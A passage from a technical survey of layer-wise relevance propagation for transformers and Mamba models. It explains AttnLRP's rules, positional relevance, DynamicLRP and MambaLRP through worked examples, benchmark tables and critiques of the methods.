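The softmax gives positive weights even when all the attention scores, or logits, are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues let a bias absorb the part of its output that does not come from the inputs. They take the actual logits $x$ as the reference point, where the derivative of weight $s_j$ with respect to logit $x_i$ is $s_j(1-s_j)$ if $i = j$ and $-s_j s_i$ otherwise. If $r_i$ is the relevance that weight $i$ received from above, the formula becomes

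$$R_i = x_i\Big(r_i - s_i\sum_j r_j\Big)$$

Suppose the logits are 2 and 0, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and all the relevance is on the first weight, so $r = (1, 0)$. The first logit receives $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$, and the second receives 0 because its value is 0. The bias absorbs the other 0.76.

Adding 1 to both logits leaves the weights at 0.88 and 0.12, because they depend only on the difference between the logits. But the first logit now receives $3 \times 0.12 = 0.36$, and the second receives $1 \times (0 - 0.12) = -0.12$, a negative score where there was none before. The sum is still 0.24. The rule therefore depends partly on how the network is written, since two networks can compute exactly the same attention weights and get different relevance for their logits.

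Multiplying by $x_i$ also keeps the rule numerically stable. Some earlier methods pass each weight's relevance straight to its logit. If a logit is 0 and receives a relevance of 0.5, the next step has to divide 0.5 among contributions that add up to 0, and the shares become enormous. Under the new rule, a logit of 0 always receives a relevance of 0.

To show the difference, Achtibat and colleagues gave LLaMa 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, a passage about Mount Everest and asked how high climbers got in 1922. The model answered 8,320 metres, and they scored how relevant each part of the input was to the digit 3. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the scores were between −4 and 4. When they replaced only the softmax rule with an earlier version, the scores ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$ and the heatmap looked like random noise.

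When the softmax is nearly certain, the rule loses almost all the relevance to the bias. With logits of 10 and 0, for example, the first weight is 0.99995, but its logit receives a relevance of only 0.0005. Inside attention, the values still receive relevance by a separate route. The classifier's output has no such route, so the researchers start from the class score before the softmax.

### Halving a product

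Attention also multiplies weights by values and queries by keys. A product of two zeros is zero, so Achtibat and colleagues argue that the bias term of a product should keep no relevance. Linearising $0.88 \times 5 = 4.4$ at the actual values gives 4.4 to each factor and a remainder of −4.4. If the factors share the remainder equally, each ends up with 2.2. In general, each of $N$ factors receives $1/N$ of the relevance.

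For an attention head, let $A$ hold the weights, $V$ the values and $O = AV$ the output. AttnLRP first divides an output's relevance among the terms $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ by the epsilon rule, then halves each share. Apart from a small stabilising term, a weight receives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp}}$$

and the values receive the other half. Chefer and colleagues' normalisation also gives half of the relevance to each matrix, but they introduced it to restore conservation, whereas Achtibat and colleagues derive the split.

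They also derive the equal split from the Shapley value. If an absent factor counts as zero, the first factor introduced contributes nothing and the second contributes the whole 4.4, so each contributes 2.2 on average. This argument depends on using zero as the baseline, which is questionable for an attention weight because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. With two tokens, a more natural baseline for the weight might be 0.5, which would give a Shapley value of 0.95 for the weight and 3.45 for the value. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers (2025)* raises another objection, that the result of equal splitting depends on the order in which a network multiplies its factors.

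### Activations and normalisation

An activation function such as GELU has one input and one output, so the identity rule gives the input all of the output's relevance. If GELU turns −1 into −0.16 and the output has a relevance of 0.5, the −1 also gets 0.5.

Linearising LayerNorm at the actual token fails because the remainder absorbs more than 99% of the relevance, as Ali and colleagues had shown. Achtibat and colleagues therefore linearise at a token of zeros. There, the slope of each normalised feature depends only on its own input, so that input receives all of that feature's relevance, including the remainder. This agrees with CP-LRP, which treats the standard deviation as a constant. The same argument applies to RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation used in many language models that does not subtract the mean.

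This derivation fits a useful rule into the theory, but it relies on a poor approximation. LayerNorm adds a small constant to the variance. If that constant is one millionth, the slope at zero is 1,000, whereas LayerNorm multiplies the centred features of an actual token with a standard deviation of 1 by about 1. The remainder therefore has to cancel nearly all of the linear part, and the rule works only because both are assigned to the same input.

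The reference point matters for the softmax too. In the example above, linearising it at zero would give the first logit 0.57 instead of 0.24. The Taylor expansion alone therefore does not determine the rules, and Achtibat and colleagues also relied on each function's behaviour at zero, numerical stability and how well the resulting maps did in tests.

### One attention head, step by step

To compare the rules, we can reuse the attention head from the discussion of CP-LRP. One token attends to two others with values of 5 and 0 and logits of 2 and 0, so the output is 4.40. AttnLRP splits this relevance equally between the value of 5 and its attention weight, giving each 2.20. The softmax rule passes $2 \times 0.12 \times 2.20 = 0.52$ from the weight to the logit, and the query and the key get 0.26 each. The remaining 1.68 goes to the bias.

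| Method | Attended token (value and key) | Token that supplied the query | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 5.45 | 1.05 | none | 6.50 |
| CP-LRP | 4.40 | 0 | none | 4.40 |
| AttnLRP | 2.46 | 0.26 | 1.68 | 4.40 |

AttnLRP gives the query some credit, which CP-LRP cannot do, but it leaves 38% of the output unassigned to any token. With logits of −2 and 0, the output is 0.60, and AttnLRP gives 0.04 to the attended token, −0.26 to the query token and 0.82 to the bias. The tokens' scores sum to −0.23 although the head's output is positive. Gradient × Input gave a sum of −1.50 in this case, so AttnLRP comes closer to the output but still gets the sign wrong.

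The halving also determines what happens when a constant is added to all the logits. The logits 3 and 1, which received 0.36 and −0.12, can be seen as 2 and 0 with 1 added to each. If the added 1 comes from a learned bias in the layer that computes the keys, the bias absorbs part of the relevance, and the two tokens receive 0.12 and 0 through their keys, as they would with logits of 2 and 0. If it comes from a feature that has the same value in every token, no bias absorbs any relevance, and the tokens receive 0.18 and −0.06. The final heatmap can therefore differ between two networks that do the same calculation.

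### The same rules as a modified gradient

Arras and colleagues proved in 2025 that AttnLRP can run as Gradient × Input with a few changes to the backward pass. The softmax needs no change, because its new rule is exactly what Gradient × Input already gives for that layer. Halving a product takes one line, which keeps the product's value but makes half of it a constant:

```python
def half(p):
    return 0.5 * p + (0.5 * p).detach()

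logits = half(q @ k.transpose(-2, -1)) / d_h**0.5
weights = logits.softmax(dim=-1)       # ordinary gradient
out = half(weights @ v)
```

LayerNorm and GELU need the same changes as in LibraGrad. This version was faster than calculating relevance explicitly at every layer, by a factor of 1.83 to 1.98 on BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 on a small Llama 3 model.

### The gamma rule for vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave clean maps for language models but noisy ones for vision transformers. They suspect that text is more robust because it consists of discrete tokens. For images, they therefore use the gamma rule, an older LRP rule that strengthens the contributions that agree with a unit's output. If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to a positive output $z_j$, it receives

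$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z^+_{ij}}{z_j + \gamma\sum_k z^+_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $z^+$ keeps only positive contributions. For a negative output, the rule strengthens the negative contributions instead. Take contributions of 6 and −5.9, which nearly cancel. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the epsilon rule's factors of 60 and −59 fall to 4.7 and −3.7, and the total is still conserved. As $\gamma$ grows, the result approaches the $z^+$ rule.

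The right $\gamma$ depends on the model. Achtibat and colleagues searched over combinations of rules and chose 0.25 for the layer that turns patches into tokens and 0.05 for most other linear layers, but kept the epsilon rule for the linear layers inside attention. Like Grad-CAM, the method therefore requires a choice of settings, although the researchers used a perturbation test to choose theirs.

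### Results on four models

Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by setting parts of the input to zero, once from the highest attribution score down and once from the lowest up. They tracked the logit of the model's answer and took the area between the two curves. A larger area is better, and a random order gives about zero. They ran this test with ViT-B/16 on 3,200 ImageNet pictures, and with LLaMa 2 on IMDB film reviews and on next-word prediction in Wikipedia articles.

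The other two models answered questions about a passage from SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension dataset. Flan-T5-XL has an encoder and a decoder. Mixtral 8x7b is a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of eight MLPs. For both, the researchers measured how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the marked answer. The bracketed numbers in the table are the overlap between all tokens with positive scores and the answer.

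| Method | ViT-B/16 | LLaMa 2, IMDB | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 (0.24) | 0.05 (0.09) |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention map | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.70) |
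| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – | – | – |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

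AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from many masked copies of the input. It used 2,000 copies per picture in this test and required too much computation for the language models.

AttnLRP had the best faithfulness score on all three tests, but on SQuAD v2 it tied with gradient-weighted attention for Flan-T5's top token, and on Mixtral, AtMan's map overlapped more with the answers than AttnLRP's. The SQuAD figures also rest on the assumption that a model uses only the answer, which the researchers acknowledge is not entirely accurate. In one example, Mixtral answers "France" when asked which country Normandy is in. AttnLRP gives its highest score to "France" in the passage, while CP-LRP gives it to "Normandy", a word the model plausibly also needed.

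The comparison leaves out the LRP methods of Voita et al. and Chefer et al., including the latter's CVPR method, because preliminary runs were unstable.

### How much the softmax rule contributed

On images, most of the gain came from the gamma rule. When Achtibat and colleagues used the epsilon rule throughout, AttnLRP scored 2.79 on ViT-B/16, only slightly above CP-LRP's 2.53. The gamma rule raised both scores by more than 3 points and left AttnLRP 0.13 ahead. With the gamma rule, AttnLRP led CP-LRP by 0.20 and 0.07 on two larger vision transformers. The researchers recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters.

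On language models, they started from CP-LRP and added AttnLRP's rules for one kind of layer at a time:

| Layers with AttnLRP's rules | LLaMa 2, IMDB | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token | Flan-T5, top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Attention, gated MLPs and router | – | – | 0.96 | – |

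Gated MLPs, such as SwiGLU, multiply two branches, and Mixtral's router multiplies each expert's output by a softmax weight. The attention rules account for about half of the total gain on LLaMa 2 and a little less on Mixtral. The rest comes from dividing relevance between the two branches of gated MLPs and from passing some of it through Mixtral's router.

Ali and colleagues had not covered gated MLPs or routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them. They chose to hold the gate constant, in keeping with the original method. AttnLRP's lead therefore comes partly from a comparison with their own extension, and someone could improve how CP-LRP treats these layers without changing how it handles the softmax.

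### Time and memory

AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass regardless of text length, whereas removing one token at a time takes 4,096 forward passes for a 4,096-token text.

AttnLRP's drawback is its memory use, because a backward pass needs the activations of every layer. Gradient checkpointing reduces this by storing only some activations and recomputing the others. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, but a second forward pass is needed. When Achtibat and colleagues explained the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 on four graphics processors with 160 GB of memory in total, AttnLRP still ran out of memory on long texts, while the perturbation method could handle the full 4,096 tokens.

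### From the Arctic to the desert

Relevance passes through every unit on its way to the input, so the backward pass also scores the hidden neurons. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find neurons worth changing in Phi-1.5, a small language model. They gave the model the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic", and ranked its MLP neurons by relevance.

Neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out. To find out what it responds to, the researchers collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most, which were about cold weather. They also compared the neuron's output weights with the model's vocabulary and found that it raised the scores of words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing".

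Another neuron in the same layer, number 4104, responds to dryness, thirst and sand. Switching off neuron 3948 and strengthening neuron 4104 changed the output from "Arctic" to "desert". Strengthening a neuron for sweets in layer 18 instead made the model write that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

The experiment shows that the chosen neurons affect the output in the expected direction. It is weaker evidence for the relevance ranking, because strengthening almost any neuron enough will change what a model writes, and the researchers report only a few prompts. The neurons are in the MLPs, which CP-LRP can score too. Unlike CP-LRP, AttnLRP can also score the queries and keys inside attention, but this experiment does not use that ability.

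### The LXT library

The researchers released their code as LXT ("LRP eXplains Transformers"). When the user loads a model, LXT replaces the necessary operations in it, and the user then runs an ordinary backward pass. According to LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution*, multiplying activation by gradient at any layer gives the relevance there.

An example in LXT's *Quickstart* uses a BERT model that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It wrongly classifies a sentence containing "they has lots of parameters" as grammatical. AttnLRP gives "has" a negative score, so the word counted against the sentence, but not enough to change the result. Chefer and colleagues' maps contain only positive scores, so they could not show this.

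The tutorial also warns that GPT-2's logits are mostly negative, which can reverse the signs of the whole heatmap on short prompts. A negative logit does not mean that the model assigns the word a low probability, because shifting every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The remedy is to explain the chosen word's logit minus the average of all the logits. Alternatively, the tutorial suggests CP-LRP for GPT-2, following Arras and colleagues.

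For vision transformers, the tutorial uses different values of $\gamma$ to draw 15 heatmaps of a photograph and suggests comparing them by eye. This has the same drawback as choosing Grad-CAM's layer by how the map looks.

The LXT 2.1 page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers as supported. Support for Qwen 3 is experimental because its attributions are skewed towards the first token. According to the page, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

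*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP's modified gradient outside language and images, to transformers that forecast time series. It averages each input's absolute relevance over many examples and uses the result as a proxy for how strongly the forecast responds to that input. Relevance also depends on the input's magnitude, so ranking inputs by relevance may not give the same order as ranking them by the strength of the response.

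### Relevance patching

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a model produce its behaviour, has its own version of leave-one-out, called activation patching. This method runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first and measures how the output changes. For example, the model should complete "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The second prompt swaps the roles, so the answer is "John". If copying one component's activation moves the model towards "John", that component helps track who receives the drink.

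Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching approximates all the effects at once. It takes the difference between a component's two activations and multiplies it by the gradient of the output measure $\mathcal L$. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with the coefficient $\rho$ that LRP uses to pass relevance down:

$$\hat c_{\mathrm{AtP}} = (n_{\mathrm{patch}} - n_{\mathrm{orig}})^\top\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial n}, \qquad \hat c_{\mathrm{RelP}} = (n_{\mathrm{patch}} - n_{\mathrm{orig}})^\top\rho$$

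Here $n$ is the component's activation. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared them with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one above. The table shows the correlations for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second. The residual stream is the running total that the residual connections carry from block to block.

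| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where the plain gradient was already accurate. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were only moderate. All the prompts follow a few templates for a single task, so these figures may not hold for free-form text.

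This evidence is stronger in one respect than a perturbation test on heatmaps, because it compares each score with the measured effect of changing that component. But it does not support AttnLRP's softmax rule in particular, because RelP used no special rule for attention in these experiments. It held LayerNorm's standard deviation constant, applied the identity rule to activation functions and, in Qwen2 and Gemma2, halved the products in gated MLPs. The improvement over attribution patching therefore comes from correcting those layers.

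In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many researchers had instead trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to extract cleaner features, because they believed individual neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. When they kept only the top 200 or so and set all other MLP neurons to their average activations, the model's preference was almost perfectly reproduced.

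Part of this result comes from Arora and colleagues' use of the activations before the MLP's last linear layer, where earlier studies had used the MLP's output. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP then closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders. It also did better than Integrated Gradients in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten.

Arora and colleagues used the same approach on questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. They held the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, and used the halving rule only in the gated MLPs.

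## Positional encoding, automatic propagation and models beyond attention

AttnLRP has a rule for every operation in a standard transformer block. However, it scores only the content of tokens, and transformers also use their order. Implementing its rules in each new model took work, and some recent models have no attention layers to apply them to.

### How a transformer encodes order

Attention by itself ignores word order. An attention layer without a mask computes the same vector for each word in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". The model therefore needs a positional encoding to distinguish the two sentences.

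BERT and the standard vision transformer learn one vector for each position and add it to the token's vector before the first block, so the model starts from $z_i = E_i + P_i$. The original 2017 transformer also added position vectors, but computed them from sines and cosines.

Many language models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, instead use rotary encoding, or RoPE. In every layer, it rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart the tokens are. Suppose the query and the key are both $(1, 0)$ before rotation and each position adds 0.5 radians. At positions 5 and 3, the angles differ by 1 radian, so the dot product is $\cos(1) = 0.54$. It is also 0.54 at positions 105 and 103, but −0.42 at positions 5 and 1.

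### Position as part of the input

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of LRP gave position no score because they defined the input as the token vectors $E_i$ alone. Positional vectors are stored values that belong to no particular word, so their relevance was lost, just as it was for biases.

Suppose one feature of the first token has the value 4, with 0.5 coming from the word and 3.5 from its position. If the feature has a relevance of 4, the epsilon rule assigns 0.5 to the word and 3.5 to the position. A map that shows only the word's share leaves out most of this relevance. In DeiT, a family of vision transformers with learned positional vectors, Bakish and colleagues found that position accounted for 16.75% of the relevance in the smallest model, 22.39% in the middle one and 9.22% in the largest.

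Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token paired with its positions, $(E_i, (P_{i,1}, \dots, P_{i,K}))$, with a separate receiver for positional relevance in each of the $K$ layers. When the encoding is added at the input, only one receiver is needed, and it takes its share by the epsilon rule:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

The same rule applies to sines and cosines because the method treats their values as a fixed table and does not propagate relevance through the functions.

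For rotary encoding, PA-LRP treats the rotation as a factor in a product, so AttnLRP's halving rule applies. If $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_i$ are the rotated query and key of token $i$ in layer $k$, the position receives

$$R(P_{i,k}) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i)$$

In the attention head from the AttnLRP discussion, the query and the key each received a relevance of 0.26. With rotary encoding, each token's position would receive 0.13. A token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of its content relevance and of its positional relevance from every layer.

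### Was the relevance really lost?

With added encodings, the old rules lose relevance because the share of $P_i$ never reaches the map. The case that they lose it with rotary encoding is weaker, because rotation by a fixed angle is linear and the epsilon rule already passes all the relevance of a rotated query to the query itself. Giving half to the rotation moves relevance that the old rules had assigned to the query.

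Bakish and colleagues' proof does not settle whether relevance is conserved in this case. It assumes that the ordinary rules assign the model's whole output to the tokens, and then adds the positional shares. The totals before and after this addition can both equal the output only if the positional shares sum to zero. Regardless of the proof, the final scores are not conserved, because the method discards negative parts.

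They also give an example, using ALiBi, in which the old rules fail completely. ALiBi adjusts each attention score according to the distance between the tokens. The model has two tokens, its queries and keys are all zero, and every value vector equals a constant $b$. The second token gives a weight of 1 to the first, purely because of the distance between them, and 0 to itself, so the output is $b$. The old rules send relevance to the values, where the constant absorbs it, and to the queries and keys, which are zero. Both tokens therefore score 0, although the output depends entirely on their positions.

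However, the example leaves out the softmax, which turns the attention scores of 1 and 0 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. These weights sum to 1 and both multiply the same $b$, so the output is $b$ whatever the tokens' positions, and relevance scores of zero are correct.

Another problem with PA-LRP's rule for ALiBi is that the relevance shares depend on the tokens' absolute positions. The rule divides the relevance of the distance $i - j$ between the two position numbers. For positions 2 and 1, the epsilon rule gives shares of 2 and −1 times the relevance (the published formula omits the minus sign). For the same two tokens at positions 102 and 101, the shares would be 102 and −101 times the relevance, although the model computes the same attention. None of the reported tests uses a model with ALiBi.

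### Results with positional relevance

On language models, Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP and with a version that uses only positional relevance. Each cell of the table lists the area under the curve in an insertion test (higher is better), followed by the error in the model's output during the same test (lower is better).

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
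|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 / 7.63 | 0.771 / 6.79 | 0.796 / 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 0.803 / 8.07 | 0.788 / 3.92 | 0.806 / 4.92 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 / 66.40 | 0.374 / 61.01 | 0.377 / 61.29 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, next word | 0.559 / 41.70 | 0.557 / 40.54 | 0.562 / 40.47 |

PA-LRP had better results than AttnLRP throughout the table, mostly by small margins. The paper reports that PA-LRP lowered the error on Tiny-LLaMA by 51.41%, but that figure matches the position-only version. The full method lowered it by 39%. In a companion test that removes tokens, AttnLRP had a slightly lower error on Tiny-LLaMA (4.03 against 4.08).

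On DeiT, PA-LRP's relevance maps matched object outlines better at all three model sizes, with mIoU rising from 50.1 to 51.4 on the largest model and from 52.9 to 55.9 on the smallest. PA-LRP also did better in all six tests that removed the lowest-scoring patches first, but worse in three of the six that removed the highest-scoring patches first.

Positional relevance alone ranks tokens about as well as AttnLRP does, but it does not isolate the effect of position. For rotary encoding, the "positional" score is half the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, which depend on the words as much as on their positions. For added encodings, $E_i$ and $P_i$ share the relevance of the same $z_i$, so an important patch tends to score highly on both. This may be why the position-only maps of DeiT cover whole animals.

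Much of the gain may come from how PA-LRP collects relevance. Without the separate receivers and the positive-only sum, its insertion score on LLaMA 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method also collected relevance in every block and kept the positive part. A fairer test of the positional rules would collect AttnLRP's query and key relevance in the same way.

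### Rules for elementary operations

Each of these methods requires someone to fit rules to a particular architecture. LXT, the library for AttnLRP, supports a fixed list of models, and even moving from Llama 2 to Llama 3 required manual changes. Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, tried to remove this work with their tool DynamicLRP.

PyTorch and similar software record a model's forward pass as a graph of elementary operations, such as additions, matrix products and exponentials. During training, they follow the graph backward to compute gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward but propagates relevance instead of gradients. It has rules for 47 operations, so in principle it can handle any model built from them.

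The difficulty is that the graph stores only what gradients need. For an addition $c = a + b$, DynamicLRP divides relevance by size:

$$R_a = R_c\,\frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}, \qquad R_b = R_c\,\frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|}$$

This requires the values of $a$ and $b$. But the derivative of a sum with respect to either term is always 1, so PyTorch discards both values to save memory.

When a value is missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which Lee and colleagues call a promise. Suppose $a$, an input to an addition, is the output of a softmax after the model has rearranged its rows. Neither the addition nor the rearrangement kept any values, but the softmax stored its output. The promise moves down the graph from the addition to the softmax, recording the rearrangement on the way. It applies the rearrangement to the stored output to recover $a$. DynamicLRP can then calculate $a$'s share of the relevance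 and pass it back through the rearrangement to the softmax.

This search always succeeds because every path ends at an input or a learned parameter, and the software stores both. The search for one promise may reach an operation that requires a second promise, whose result must then be passed to the first. In residual connections, two branches can end up waiting for each other, so DynamicLRP allows a promise's search to run ahead of the normal order of calculation. DynamicLRP saves the paths it finds and reuses them the next time it explains the same model.

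### Coverage, accuracy and speed

Lee and colleagues counted the operations in 15 models for images, text and sound. DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,464 of the 31,465 operations, and the one without a rule was in a speech model. The tool can therefore run on nearly everything they tried, but having a rule for every operation doesn't guarantee a good map.

The accuracy tests are more informative on that point. The first four rows of the table give the area between the two removal curves, as in AttnLRP's tests. The other rows give the proportion of questions for which the top token was within the correct answer.

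| Model and data | Integrated Gradients | Existing LRP tool | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNette | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, film reviews | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wikipedia | 1.68 | 3.16 | 2.59 |
| BERT, SQuAD v2 | 0.438 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| RoBERTa-large, SQuAD v2 | 0.353 | not supported | 0.937 |
| Flan-T5-large, SQuAD v2 | 0.798 | not supported | 0.951 |

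DynamicLRP matched or beat the existing tools on images and on BERT, and it worked on two models that those tools did not support. But on Llama, AttnLRP's specialised version did clearly better on both tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because DynamicLRP spreads relevance more evenly over important tokens, while the test gives better results for sharp peaks. However, the test uses only the order of the scores, so the sharpness of a peak cannot affect the result unless the order also changes.

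The rule for addition is a more likely cause. For terms of 100 and −99, it gives both almost the same positive share, as Chefer and colleagues' normalisation did, whereas the epsilon rule keeps their opposite signs. Lee and colleagues also used the gamma rule, with $\gamma = 1$ on Llama and $\gamma = 0.001$ for question answering. With the tool, users don't have to write code for a new architecture, but they still have to choose settings such as $\gamma$.

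The overhead depends on the number of promises and the length of their searches. ViT-B/16 needs 224 promises for 779 operations, and RoBERTa-large needs 243 for 1,465. The longest search covers 227 steps in ViT-B/16 and 438 in RoBERTa-large. Runs after the first reuse the saved paths and skip the search, and the remaining overhead grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Lee and colleagues describe the method as efficient for models with up to billions of parameters, though the largest language model in their accuracy tests has about one billion.

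### Mamba, a model without attention

Mamba is a 2023 architecture that replaces attention with a selective state-space model. It reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running state $h_t$, so its computing time grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. At each step it updates the state with the new input $x_t$ and produces an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

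$\bar A_t$ controls how much of the old state to keep, $\bar B_t$ how much of the input to take in, and $C_t$ what to read out of the state. The model is selective because all three depend on the input. It processes tokens in order, so the update needs no positional encoding.

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted LRP to the Mamba architecture. Like Ali and colleagues (2022), they started from Gradient × Input and checked whether each operation conserves relevance. They found three that do not.

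The activation function SiLU is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. At $x = 1$ its output is 0.73, but Gradient × Input gives 0.93 because the gradient also includes the change in the sigmoid. Treating the sigmoid as a constant when computing the gradient brings the result back to 0.73. LibraGrad later applied the same fix to GELU.

Gradient × Input fails on the state update for a similar reason. Suppose the old state is 2 and the model keeps half of it. The new input is 3, and the model multiplies it by a factor that is itself 0.2 times the input, or 0.6. The new state is $1 + 1.8 = 2.8$. Gradient × Input gives 1 to the old state but 3.6 to the input, because a larger input also raises its own factor, so the total is 4.6. MambaLRP treats $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, so the input gets 1.8 and the total equals the new state, 2.8.

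This applies CP-LRP's treatment of attention weights to a different setting, with the same limitation. A word receives no relevance through the update for making the model keep or discard earlier information.

The third operation is a gate, which multiplies the output of the state-space model by a second branch computed from the same input. Gradient × Input doubles the relevance here, as it does for any product, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues halve it, as AttnLRP does for products in attention.

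They tested the complete method with the same measure, the area between the two removal curves. The table shows results for the largest of their three language models and for Vim-S, an image classifier built from Mamba blocks. MambaAttr rewrites Mamba's calculation as a form of attention and combines that attention with gradients. "Basic LRP" corrects only the normalisation.

| Method (higher is better) | Mamba-2.8B, film reviews | Mamba-2.8B, medical biographies | Vim-S, ImageNet |
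|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| MambaAttr | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| Basic LRP | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

Most of the improvement on Vim-S comes from the repair to the state update. Removing it lowers the score from 4.715 to 0.144, while removing the SiLU repair lowers it only to 4.618 and removing the gate repair to 4.022. In transformers, by contrast, correcting LayerNorm had usually mattered more than correcting attention.

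Holding one of the gate's branches constant conserves relevance just as well as halving does, but it scored only 3.592 on Vim-S, worse than leaving the relevance doubled. The same happened on film reviews with the smallest language model, where the scores were 1.577 with a constant branch, 1.721 with no repair and 1.978 with halving. Checking for conservation was therefore enough to find the faulty operation, but not to choose the better repair.

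The gamma rule, which had greatly improved AttnLRP on vision transformers, made little difference here. On Vim-S, it raised the score by at most 0.03, when used only in the convolution layers. Using it in the linear layers as well lowered the score.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then used the method to examine how far back in a text Mamba uses information. They gave the smallest model 127 long texts and scored the relevance of the input tokens to each word it generated. Most of the relevant tokens were near the end, but some were thousands of tokens earlier. For example, when the model gave 1972 as the year of an album, it used dates from much earlier in the text.

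### One operation, two rules

Writing propagation rules is now routine for models that recombine familiar components. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that combine images and text. The standard procedure for new operations is now to compute Gradient × Input, find where the total changes, and then either hold a factor constant or halve the product. Researchers still need an argument or an experiment to choose between these two fixes.

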